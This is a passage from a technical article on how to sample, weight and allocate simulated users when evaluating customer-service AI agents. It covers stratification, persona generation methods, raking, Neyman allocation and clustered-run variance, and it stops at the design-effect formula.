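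The drawback is that comparing hostile with friendly customers then also means comparing customers who want refunds with customers who don't. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a cooperative customer with a cold crepe accepts a voucher and gives a satisfaction score of 4. In another, an uncooperative customer with a dry rice cake refuses to send a photo, demands a full refund and gives a 2. Nobody can tell from this pair whether the customer's manner or the demand lowered the score. Separating the two would require a polite customer who insists on a refund and a hostile one who is happy with an apology, but the paper's sample conversations about food include neither.

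The sampling steps don't create the link between hostility and refunds, though, because they assign the demand by difficulty class rather than cooperativeness level. If half the customers come from each class and every Hard customer has a rigid demand, the share with a rigid demand would be 50% at level 1, 60% at level 2, 45% at levels 3 and 4, and 50% at level 5. The most hostile customers would insist on refunds as often as the most helpful ones. The program would need another rule to produce the realistic pattern. The steps also don't assign the Preference-learning type to a class, so customers who would prefer a refund but are willing to negotiate may hardly appear.

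A crossed test can separate the two effects, and analysis weights can then restore the real mix in the overall score. Here is an invented population of food-delivery complaints, with a test of 80 conversations:

| | Uncooperative, refund only | Uncooperative, flexible | Cooperative, refund only | Cooperative, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 18% | 4% | 9% | 69% |
| Conversations in proportion | 14.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 55.2 |
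| Conversations in a crossed test | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Analysis weight in the crossed test | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.76 |

A proportional test would have only about three uncooperative customers with flexible demands, while the crossed test has twenty. Khedar and colleagues designed their persona scheme for factorial experiments of this kind, in which the complexity of the request varies separately from the persona.

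All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the population shares. Khedar and colleagues publish every distribution and threshold they use, so others can replace them. Gao and colleagues publish their level probabilities and describe the sampler as aligned with empirical data, but their paper gives no counts from the logs and no estimation method. Round numbers such as 0.25 and 0.30, and tails of exactly 0.10 in both classes, suggest that the probabilities were chosen rather than measured. The paper also doesn't report how common Easy and Hard disputes are among Meituan's customers, so readers can't combine the two scores into one that reflects real traffic.

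Other benchmarks have the same gap. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), which tests agents with users who change their goals partway through a conversation, gives more tasks to a moderately experienced persona on the grounds that such users are the majority in real support work. That may well be right, but the claim needs supporting data.

### Turning shares into whole conversations

InteractCS-RL's sampler draws each customer's level at random, so the number at each level varies between test sets. An Easy test set of 80 customers would average 16 at level 2, and a Hard one of the same size would average 24. But in about one in twelve pairs of such sets, the Easy set would have at least as many level-2 customers as the Hard set. Stratified sampling in the strict sense prevents this by fixing the number of customers at each level beforehand.

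For 80 Easy customers, the shares give whole numbers (8, 16, 24, 24 and 8), but usually they don't. In the invented population above, the ideal sizes are 14.4, 3.2, 7.2 and 55.2, and rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 79 conversations instead of 80.

The largest-remainder method, which some countries also use to share out seats in parliament, solves this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, used it to build groups of simulated people that matched the participants in earlier studies. The method has three steps:

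1. Multiply each stratum's share by the total number of conversations to get its ideal size.
2. Round every ideal size down.
3. Give the leftover conversations, one each, to the strata with the largest fractions.

Rounding down gives 14, 3, 7 and 55, which leaves one conversation unassigned. It goes to the first stratum, which has the largest fractional part, 0.4, so the final sizes are 15, 3, 7 and 55. Uncooperative customers who want only a refund make up 18.75% of the test instead of 18%. An analysis weight of 0.18 / 0.1875, or 0.96, corrects the difference.

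Small strata can be left out of the test set. A group that makes up 0.3% of the population has an ideal size of 0.24 in a test of 80 conversations, so it will probably get none, and weighting can't correct for a group with no data. The evaluator can guarantee every stratum a minimum number of conversations or merge the smallest strata.

The method can also shrink a stratum when the test set grows. Suppose three strata have shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. With ten conversations, the ideal sizes are about 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, and the method gives 4, 4 and 2. With eleven, the ideal sizes are about 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, and the method gives 5, 5 and 1. An evaluator who extends an existing test set should therefore keep the old conversations and adjust the weights rather than recalculate the sizes.

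The procedure in the security and privacy study then fills each stratum with records of real people from US census data. If a stratum has too few records, the program adds randomly chosen people from the rest of the pool until the test set is the right size, so the mix may no longer match the plan.

### Drawing attributes that belong together

That study calculates the size of each stratum by multiplying the separate shares for sex, education and age. This is correct only if the three are independent, and in real populations they aren't, since older people have often had less schooling. The error can be large. In the invented food-delivery population, 22% of customers are uncooperative and 27% will accept only a refund. Multiplying these shares puts 6% of customers in both groups, but the correct figure is 18%.

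The alternative is to draw attributes one after another, with each depending on those already drawn. For the food-delivery customers, the program would draw cooperativeness first, then give a refund-only demand to 82% of uncooperative customers (18 out of 22) and 12% of cooperative ones (9 out of 78). This reproduces all four population shares. An evaluator who wanted to separate the effects of cooperativeness and demand could draw the two independently.

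*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale. It is a system for testing AI products with simulated users, and its population contains 8.3 billion persona records, nearly all of them synthetic. Each record can have up to 1,290 attributes, from age and region to risk tolerance and taste in music. A dependency graph with 6,999 arrows specifies which attributes influence which others. The graph has no loops, so the program can always draw an attribute after the ones that influence it. No dataset covers all 1,290 attributes together, so the team added arrows where a source reported one attribute broken down by another.

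For each possible value of an attribute, the program starts with how common the value is in the whole population. It multiplies this by an adjustment for each parent, then by 1 if the combination is possible and 0 if it isn't. Finally it rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\pi(v)$ for the overall share of a value, $q(v)$ for its share given one parent, and $m(v)$ for the 0-or-1 rule, a case with two parents at full strength is

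$$P(v) \propto \pi(v)\cdot\frac{q_1(v)}{\pi(v)}\cdot\frac{q_2(v)}{\pi(v)}\cdot m(v)$$

The paper works through English proficiency for somebody whose primary language is English and who lives in North America. The numbers are illustrative.

| Proficiency | Overall share | Given English as primary language | Given North America | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 (ruled out) | 0% |
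| Basic | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

The rule removes impossible combinations but keeps unusual ones at a low rate. For example, the population can still include a few North Americans who have English as a primary language but only basic proficiency in it. This is useful in an agent test because evaluators often want to find these rare customers.

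But multiplying the adjustments can count the same evidence twice. North America has many native speakers of English largely because English is the primary language of most people there, and the language adjustment already accounts for that. In the example, language alone gives a 60% chance of native proficiency, and adding the region raises it to about 75%, but the true figure could be closer to 60%. The formula has a strength setting that can weaken each adjustment, but choosing it well requires the missing data on all three attributes together.

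Some attributes are correlated because they share a cause, so the graph includes 18 hidden factors, such as financial security. The program draws a person's level of financial security first, lets it influence all the related attributes, and then leaves it out of the record. A sampler for customer service could treat a bad day as a hidden factor that makes a simulated user's messages shorter, their patience lower and their demand firmer.

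Even a good graph can drift from the real population, so Li, Hao and colleagues also calibrate the roughly one million records they have released. About 600,000 come from human sources such as biographies, product reviews and surveys, which overrepresent some groups. The researchers choose the other 400,000 from the synthetic records to compensate. If a group should make up 10% of the million, it needs about 100,000 records, so if the human sources supply 70,000, the target is 30,000 synthetic ones. If the human sources supply 120,000, synthetic records can't correct the excess, and the release notes list the mismatch.

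The calibration covers only age, region, gender and whether people live in urban or rural areas. It doesn't cover patience, temper or how much people disclose, so the released population can have the wrong number of impatient pensioners even if it has the right number of rural ones. For an agent test, an error in patience probably matters more than an error in demographics. The calibration also doesn't show whether a language model given one of these records will behave like the person described.

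Evaluators seldom want a cross-section of everybody. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which builds on MatrAIx's graph, also draws groups that deliberately overrepresent uncommon but important users or people likely to have trouble with the task. A community-health study might include extra people who can't afford care or find medical information hard to follow. An overall score from such a group needs analysis weights, and calculating those weights requires a record of how the group was drawn. With every run, MatrAIx stores the pool of eligible personas, the sampling procedure, the random seed, the population the evaluator requested and the one the program drew.

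## Whose users should the mix represent?

Analysis weights can convert one mix of users into another, but the evaluator still has to decide which mix the score should describe. The shoe shop might want to know how many of next quarter's conversations will fail, which customers the agent serves worst, or whether some unusual customer could get the agent to do something expensive. No single test population suits all of these purposes.

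### Three aims

To forecast failures, the shop needs a mix of simulated users that matches the customers it expects. If the mix is right and the simulated users behave like people, the success rate, without correction, estimates how many requests the agent will complete per hundred conversations. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to launch the agent. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) matches its personas to a general population. Its sampler draws age, gender, education, occupation and income together from census data, so each combination is as common as it is among real people. A language model then fills in the rest of the persona.

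A matched test contains few rare customers. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers mix two languages in their messages, and the agent fails 30% of them. A matched test of 200 conversations has only a 45% chance of including at least one such failure.

Covering every stratum evenly answers a different question: with which users does the agent do worst, and by how much? It also suits an evaluator who doesn't yet know the population shares, because anyone can combine the stratum success rates later. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, give a simple rule for it. CoEval generates fresh test questions for a chosen task and has a panel of language models grade the answers. Its strata are combinations of question attributes, such as topic and difficulty, but the rule works equally well for users. With a budget of $N$ items and $|\mathcal{S}|$ strata, each stratum $s$ gets at least

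$$n_s \ge \left\lfloor \frac{N}{|\mathcal{S}|} \right\rfloor$$

Five levels of cooperativeness, three of difficulty and two of expertise make 30 strata. With 200 conversations, each stratum gets at least six, which uses 180. The sampler distributes the other 20 so that each attribute stays balanced on its own, with four more for each level of cooperativeness and ten more for each level of expertise. CoEval also reports how many items each stratum received. If there are more strata than conversations, no stratum is guaranteed a conversation.

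An even mix still depends on how the evaluator divides users into strata. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded with 90% of cooperative users and 50% of uncooperative ones, for an even average of 70%. If the evaluator splits the uncooperative users into hostile and evasive ones, and the agent succeeds with half of each, the even average drops to 63%, although neither the agent nor the customers have changed. The plain average therefore means little, and the useful result of an even test is the success rate in each stratum.

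The third aim is to find failures, so the evaluator overweights difficult or unusual users. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) argues that outliers often cause the critical failures in a stress test, and that leaving them out creates "a false sense of robustness". If the shop gives 20 of its 200 conversations to customers who mix languages, its chance of seeing at least one of those failures rises from 45% to 99.9%. Overweighting is the best choice when one failure is very costly, such as a refund to the wrong account, or when developers need examples to fix.

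Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) judge their simulated users by this standard in *SAGE*. The simulated users revealed an average of 38.6 distinct faults in a sales agent, compared with 14.0 in conversations with people. A language model compiled the lists, and in a check, about a quarter of the faults it listed did not match those that human experts found. Even a perfect list wouldn't show how many customers will run into each fault.

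Simulated users can also be difficult in ways that real people aren't. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined the personality instructions in some τ-bench tasks, such as "You are extremely distraught". Given that instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was upset. Removing all such instructions raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. When they then gave the simulated users the writing styles of real people, the success rate fell by only 3.5 points. Some of the failures in a test full of difficult users may therefore come from overacting by the simulator.

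### Drawing for one aim and reporting for another

An evaluator can oversample a rare group to study it closely and still report a figure for the whole population. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) publishes the numbers needed to do this in its study of how people confide in a companion chatbot, which offers emotional support. The study uses real conversations, but the arithmetic is the same for simulated ones.

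The chatbot performed well in only about 650 of the 18,383 conversations that passed the researchers' filters. A proportional sample of 999 would have contained about 35 good conversations, so the researchers instead drew 333 from each of three quality levels.

| Chatbot's performance | Conversations | Population share | Sampling share | Sampling weight | Analysis weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
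| Good | 653 | 3.6% | 33.3% | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 15,501 | 84.3% | 33.3% | 46.55 | 2.53 |
| Poor | 2,231 | 12.1% | 33.3% | 6.70 | 0.36 |

A sampled conversation's sampling weight is the number of conversations in the population that it represents. Its analysis weight is the sampling weight divided by 18.4, the ratio of population size to sample size. Both sets of weights produce the same average.

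As an invented example, suppose people confide something personal in 90% of the good conversations, 30% of the mixed ones and 10% of the poor ones. The plain average over the sample is 43%, but the weighted average is 30% because most real conversations are mixed. Liu and colleagues require any average across the three levels to be labelled as weighted or unweighted. Only the weighted average describes the 18,383 conversations rather than the 999 in the sample. Weights this unequal also make an overall estimate less precise.

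Weighting can't make the result apply to conversations the researchers filtered out. They started with 34,919 and removed, among others, those with users in acute crisis and those without enough personal material. Even a correctly weighted average will therefore overstate how much the chatbot's users as a whole confide in it.

### Weights worked out after the test

Evaluators sometimes learn the population shares only after running the conversations. They can then post-stratify, which means sorting the finished conversations into strata and applying the usual analysis weights. This requires the share of every stratum, but companies often know only the totals for each trait separately.

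Raking works from those totals. Suppose the company in the previous section's invented food-delivery example knows that 22% of its customers are uncooperative and 27% would accept only a refund, but not how often the two traits occur together. It has also labelled 167 past complaints, in which both traits are more common than among its customers overall. Raking reweights the complaints to match the first total, then the second, and repeats until both fit.

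| | Uncooperative, refund only | Uncooperative, flexible | Cooperative, refund only | Cooperative, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled complaints | 72 | 8 | 18 | 69 |
| After matching cooperativeness | 19.8% | 2.2% | 16.1% | 61.9% |
| After matching demand | 14.9% | 2.5% | 12.1% | 70.5% |
| After many rounds | 18% | 4% | 9% | 69% |
| Starting from 20 of each instead | 5.9% | 16.1% | 21.1% | 56.9% |

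The fourth row is the true population, which raking recovers because the sample had the right association between the traits and only the totals were wrong. The last row starts from a crossed test with 20 conversations in each group and also matches both totals. But raking can't restore the association that a crossed test removes, so it gives the same wrong shares as multiplying the two totals. An evaluator with a crossed test should therefore estimate the joint shares from real conversations and apply them to the test afterwards.

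All these methods also depend on choosing the right population to match. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 Americans who use AI assistants. Zou multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by the group's estimated rate of AI use, then weighted the sample to match the result. Survey researchers normally weight such a sample to match all adults, but that would have pulled it towards people who don't use AI.

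The shoe shop can do the same with contact rates. If 30% of its customers are over 60 and they use the support chat three times as often as everyone else, they account for 56% of its conversations. A persona set that matches the shop's customer list or the national census would include far too few people over 60.

### What chat logs leave out

Past conversations are the obvious source of shares, but somebody has to label them. Suppose 20% of customers are uncooperative, and a language model recognises 80% of them but also mislabels 10% of the cooperative ones. It will report that 24% are uncooperative. If $t$ is the rate of correct detection and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the corrected share is

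$$W = \frac{W_{\text{observed}} - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. A third of the conversations labelled uncooperative are actually cooperative, so personas written from them will be milder than intended. To find $t$ and $f$, the evaluator needs a sample that people have labelled carefully, and even people may disagree. When Liu and colleagues had five raters sort 145 pieces of personal information by depth, the majority agreed with the original label for only 35% of the deepest items, when guessing would give 33%. Demographic labels are also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues inferred users' ages from their messages and chose the right age bracket 56% of the time, counting only cases in which the system made a prediction.

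Logs also leave people out. Zhu and colleagues took their profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and kept only conversations with at least three substantive turns, so anyone who lost patience after one exchange is missing. In a shop's logs, a customer who writes "Boots don't fit" and leaves at the first question gives the labeller almost no information, and a customer who telephones because the last chat was useless doesn't appear at all. Some filters also change the unit being counted from conversations to people. Liu and colleagues kept one conversation per person so that nobody would count twice, which is sensible for a study of people, but a shop that wants to forecast failed conversations should keep every conversation from a customer who writes in each week.

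Shares also go out of date. January may bring more returns and more annoyed customers than June. If the test has enough conversations in every stratum, the shop can apply new weights to the old results, as long as the agent and the customers within each stratum stay the same.

A harder problem is that some customers in a log turned hostile because of the service they got. This also affects Meituan's cooperativeness scores. Suppose 15% of customers arrive hostile, and the old agent provokes 10% of the rest. The log will show 23.5% hostile customers. A better agent that provokes only 2% of the rest would face 16.7%. If the evaluator makes 23.5% of simulated users hostile from their first message, the old agent's mistakes will lower the new agent's score. Labelling customers only by what they write before the agent's first reply avoids most of this. The evaluator can also make hostility conditional,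 as Shim and colleagues did with users who lose their temper only when something goes wrong.

A behaviour may also be missing from the logs because the old agent was too poor to give users a chance to show it. The companion chatbot performed well in only 2.28% of the conversations the researchers rated, so its users seldom had reason to confide in it. In one set of 100 personas, a language model had to infer 89% of the deepest items because nobody had said them. Liu and colleagues then trained simulated users on different data and measured the share of personas that revealed more than surface facts to a good chatbot but not to a bad one, minus the share that did the opposite. The result was 61% after training on synthetic conversations and 8% after training on real ones alone.

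It is less clear how strongly real people respond to a better chatbot. An apparent link between the chatbot's behaviour and how much people confided shrank by more than two-thirds, to a level compatible with zero, when the language model judged the two sides of the conversation in separate calls.

### Evolving personas from human conversations

Persona Policies, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, searches automatically for realistic users by using recorded conversations to improve a program that writes personas. For each task, the program prompts a language model to propose several people at once and mark which traits apply to each. It then expands each proposal into a page of instructions on how that person types, what they hold back and how they react.

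The researchers test a version of the program by having its simulated users talk to an agent. They reduce each conversation to 19 numbers, computed only from the user's messages. The numbers cover the four dimensions of behaviour from Zhou and colleagues' study: eight for communication style, three for disclosure, five for clarification (including pushback) and three for reactions to errors. For retail and airline tasks, the researchers compare these numbers with those from that study's 495 human conversations.

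Two scores come out of this comparison. Human-likeness is the average probability that a classifier, trained to tell people from the default simulated user, assigns to "human". Coverage asks how well a set of personas $F$ and the set of human conversations $H$ overlap when each conversation is a point in 19-dimensional space:

$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

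The first term is large if some people have no persona near them, and the second is large if some personas resemble nobody. The coverage score is 1 minus the ratio of the error to twice the average distance between people, with a minimum of 0. A language model then rewrites the program using the scores and a critique of the best and worst conversations. The search runs for up to 70 rounds.

On retail tasks with a Qwen model as the user, human-likeness rose from 0.11 with the default user to 0.78 with the evolved personas, and people scored 0.95. Coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, about the same as the 0.61 for people. The coverage comparison with people favors the personas, because it uses ten personas per task but only three people, and a larger group has higher coverage. Human judges took 80.4% of the evolved users for human, compared with 46.5% of the default ones and 80.0% of real people.

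"Human-like" here depends a lot on message length. In a classifier for a different user model, three features (the rate of very short messages, the average length and the variation in length) accounted for about two-thirds of the weight.

### Why coverage doesn't fix frequency

The coverage score shows whether each kind of user is present but reflects little of how common that kind is. In an invented example, ten people have talked to the agent, eight of them terse and two wordy. The distance between the two kinds is 1. Three evaluators each make ten personas. Overlap is the part of the distribution that personas and people share, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each kind.

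| Personas | Coverage score | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 terse, 2 wordy | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 terse, 9 wordy | 1.00 | 30% |
| 10 terse | 0.72 | 80% |

The second set gets a perfect coverage score even though its mix is almost the reverse of the real one. Every person has an identical persona and vice versa, so every nearest-neighbour distance is zero. The third set is much closer to the real mix but scores lower because it has no wordy users.

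*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also reports an average overlap with people, across the 19 features, of 79% for the evolved users and 56% for the default users. For words per message, the figures are 86% and 16%. The length of the opening message was harder to match, with an overlap of 53% for the evolved users. The evolved mix is therefore closer to the human one, even though the search never directly rewarded the right frequencies. But each overlap covers only one feature, so the average could be high even if the features occur in the wrong combinations.

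An evaluator could correct the frequencies afterwards by assigning each human conversation to the nearest persona and weighting each persona by its share of the conversations. In the second set above, the one terse persona would get a weight of 80% and the nine wordy ones would share the remaining 20%. The weighted mix would still match only the people in the reference data, who for retail and airline tasks were Zhou and colleagues' paid role-players.

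### Was the friction built in?

The search began with four traits: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. To check whether these starting traits explained the difficult users it found, the researchers repeated the retail search with four cooperative ones: polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient. The new run ended up slightly better, with human-likeness of 0.84 against 0.80 and coverage of 0.70 against 0.62, so the initial list of traits can't explain the difficult users.

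The experiment does not rule out another possible source, because both runs used the same instructions for the critique that guides each rewrite. Those instructions give overly cooperative behaviour "lacking any realistic friction" as an example of a weakness. The classifier adds to the pressure towards less cooperative personas, because it learned to recognise people by how they differ from a cooperative default. The coverage score limits this effect, since it falls if personas become more hostile than anyone in the human data. A run with neutral critique instructions would be a better test.

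The researchers also tested whether practice with these users helps an agent with real people. They trained one copy of a Gemma agent on successful conversations with default users and another on a mixture of default and evolved users, using the same amount of data for each. 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, and the agent trained only on default users succeeded in 29.5%.

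The reported 23% improvement is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. With 123 and 116 chats, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +19 points, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each person contributing several chats. Comparing the agents within each task showed a clearer advantage, with about twice the odds of success. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2% of chats, which also suggests an improvement, but the drop is close to the margin of error.

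The study's design may have helped the agent trained on the mixture. The chat page revealed facts to participants a few at a time, so they couldn't put everything in the first message, and showed optional cards suggesting what to do next or how their character might feel. This made participants less forthcoming than they might have been, and many of the evolved users behave the same way. The study also tested training, so it doesn't show that an agent's success rate with evolved users predicts its success rate with people. In Kantharuban and Mueller's tests, the most human-looking personas gave the least accurate rate.

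### Which kinds of user, and how many of each

Other groups draw their personas from different sources, and most focus on variety. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, for example, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulate programmers to train coding agents.

| Method | Where the personas come from | What determines how common each kind is |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | A program evolved against human conversations | The program's choice of ten people per task |
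| Zhu and colleagues | 7,275 WildChat users | Random draws from those users |
| Shea and colleagues | Customer profiles and company documents | One pass through everything the agent should do |
| Paglieri and colleagues | A program evolved to spread people out | Even spacing along chosen traits |
| Li and colleagues | Histories of people using coding agents | One profile per person, then deliberate diversification |

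Only Zhu and colleagues preserve the frequencies of a real group, the WildChat users who remained after filtering. That group is young and educated, and each person counts once regardless of how often they used the chatbot. Each profile lists up to 15 writing habits with examples from the person's own messages, so it is strong evidence that such a user exists but weak evidence of how many such users will contact a shoe shop.

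Shea and colleagues base their simulated customers on company information. For each of the agent's functions, their program finds related information and invents a suitable customer. This guarantees that every function gets tested, but a request that customers make once a year gets as much testing as one they make every hour. The profiles also draw on marketing descriptions of the company's most valuable customers, who may not be the ones struggling with its agent.

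Li and colleagues want varied simulated users because an agent in training benefits from working with many kinds of programmer. They summarise each real user's history as a profile, then diversify the profiles while preserving how the users interact. Diversifying can change the proportions of different types of user, so the finished set is a poor guide to how common each type is among real users.

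Paglieri and colleagues make the strongest claim for putting coverage first. They argue that anyone with a population covering every kind of person can later resample it to match any target. They also compared the answers of 100 personas per method with those of 1,000 people on a personality questionnaire. The personas they generated for variety covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 51.5% for a set built from US demographic statistics, and also matched the human distribution more closely. The likely reason is that language models give similar, agreeable answers whatever demographic details the persona contains.

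Resampling can make a rare persona more common, but it can't supply one that the generator never produced. In the same test, more than a third of the human range had no persona nearby, while a separate group of real people covered 91.1% of it. The evaluator has to find those gaps and write new personas to fill them before weights can help.

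## How many conversations should each group of users get?

If every group gets some conversations and its results are weighted by its share of the user population, the overall score is right on average however the conversations are split. The split still affects how far a single test's score is likely to land from the true score, and how much the evaluator learns about each group.

In an invented example, the shoe shop can run 300 test conversations. Cooperative customers account for 70% of its real conversations, curt ones for 20% and hostile ones for 10%. The agent succeeds in 90% of conversations with cooperative customers, 60% with curt ones and 30% with hostile ones, so its true score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 78%. The shop doesn't know these success rates and runs the test to estimate them.

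### The error in a stratified score

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it would typically fall from the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors. A single conversation that succeeds with probability $p_h$ has a variance of $p_h(1-p_h)$. Averaging over $n_h$ conversations divides that by $n_h$, and multiplying the stratum's success rate by its population share $W_h$ multiplies the variance by $W_h^2$. The variance of the overall score is the sum over strata:

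$$\text{Var}(\hat S) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = p_h(1-p_h)$$

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. A proportional split gives the three strata 210, 60 and 30 conversations, and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. With a simple random sample of 300, it is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 300), or 2.4 points. The random sample has a larger standard error because it might contain 20 hostile customers or 40, and the score depends on that number.

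The proportional split can still be improved. Adding one conversation to a stratum lowers its term in the sum by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. Starting from 210, 60 and 30, an extra curt customer reduces the variance 2.7 times as much as an extra cooperative one, so the shop should move some conversations from cooperative to curt customers. Moving them stops helping when $W_h\sigma_h/n_h$ is the same in every stratum. That condition gives Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to its population share times its standard deviation:

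$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\,\sigma_j}$$

For the shop, the products are 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.210, 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098 and 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046. Dividing each by their total and multiplying by 300 gives 178, 83 and 39 conversations.

| Split | Cooperative | Curt | Hostile | Error of overall score | Error for hostile customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 210 | about 60 | about 30 | 2.4 | about 8.4 |
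| Proportional | 210 | 60 | 30 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Neyman | 178 | 83 | 39 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| At least 60 per stratum | 164 | 76 | 60 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Equal, with correct weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall score, but its gain over proportional allocation is usually small. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result falls only from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.3 at 90%, so the best split tends to be close to the proportional one. The gain is larger if the agent almost never fails with some group, since the standard deviation at 99% is only 0.1.

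Equal allocation is no better than a simple random sample for the overall score, but it nearly halves the error for hostile customers. If the shop forgot the weights under equal allocation, the plain average would be about 60% instead of 78%, however many conversations it ran.

Most evaluators probably want the split in the fourth row, which guarantees hostile customers 60 conversations and divides the rest by Neyman's rule. The overall score is as precise as with the proportional split, and the error for the rarest group is almost a third lower.

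An evaluator who needs a usable success rate for every stratum should first decide how many conversations each stratum needs. When the success rate is near 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 96 conversations. Three strata would need about 290 in total, which is manageable, but thirty would need almost 2,900.

Cost can also change the split, because a conversation with a hostile customer may run to many more turns. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives the classical adjustment, which divides each stratum's share of the sample by the square root of its cost per conversation. If a conversation with a hostile customer costs four times as much as one with any other customer, the ratio of hostile to other conversations should be half what Neyman's rule alone would give.

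### Standard deviations nobody knows yet

Neyman's rule requires knowing the success rates that the test is supposed to measure, so testers usually run a pilot first. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes asking a language model each question a few times, estimating each question's standard deviation, and then dividing the remaining budget by Neyman's rule.

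A small pilot can badly skew the allocation. If the shop starts with five conversations per stratum, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five cooperative customers succeed, which makes their estimated standard deviation zero. The rule then gives no further conversations to this group, which makes up 70% of the population. With only five results from the group, the overall score has a standard error of more than nine points, and the usual formula understates it by counting the group's error as zero. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a general result by the economists Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

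One safeguard is to set minimums. The allocation procedure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) keeps every estimated variance at or above a small positive number and gives each stratum a minimum number of samples. Another safeguard is to update the allocation during the test. *TS-Neyman* (2026) revises its estimates as results come in and uses the remaining uncertainty about each stratum to decide where to sample next, so one lucky streak doesn't determine the whole allocation.

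The possible gain is modest even when the estimates are good. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted test questions into strata by how much the meaning of a stand-in model's answers varied. Compared with uniform random sampling, equal and proportional allocation reduced mean squared error by about 9%, and an approximate Neyman rule reduced it by 16%. Typical error fell by less than 5% with equal or proportional allocation and by about 8.5% with the Neyman rule. A shop with 300 conversations and no earlier results is safer with a proportional split and a minimum per stratum.

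### What effective sample size leaves out

Survey researchers often summarise the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size. With $w_i$ as the analysis weight of conversation $i$, the formula that the statistician Leslie Kish made standard is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In Zou's survey of AI users, weighting 1,999 people by age, education and industry gave an effective sample size of about 1,300, compared with about 1,800 when weighting only by age and education. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every question.

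That is why Kish's formula can mislead in a stratified test. With equal allocation, the shop's weights are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 185. A simple random sample of 185 would have a standard error of 3.0 points, but the stratified test's standard error is 2.4, about the same as for a random sample of 300. The formula is a fair guide when results are about equally variable in every group and have little to do with the weights. The shop's test doesn't meet these conditions, because the most heavily weighted customers are also the most predictable.

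The formula also ranks the splits wrongly, giving 300 for the proportional split and 286 for Neyman's, although Neyman's is more precise. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* recommends the formula as a check on existing weighted samples and advises against using it to design new ones. An evaluator who has the results should calculate the standard error directly from them.

Repetition causes an error in the opposite direction. Kish's formula for weights and the variance formula for stratified samples both treat conversations as independent, which is wrong if the 100 hostile conversations are really 20 conversations run five times each.

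### Why ten runs are not ten customers

If an agent can't process a refund in one conversation, it will probably fail when the same simulated customer asks again. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of error. For $M$ tasks with $R$ runs each,

$$\text{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{R}\right)$$

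where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and $v$ is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the second term. New tasks shrink both.

Their example has 20 tasks with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, and 20 runs of each task. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Accounting for which task each result came from gives 7.3 points, almost three times as much. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of about 6.5 points, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

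A quick way to estimate the damage is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, it is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (R-1)\rho$$

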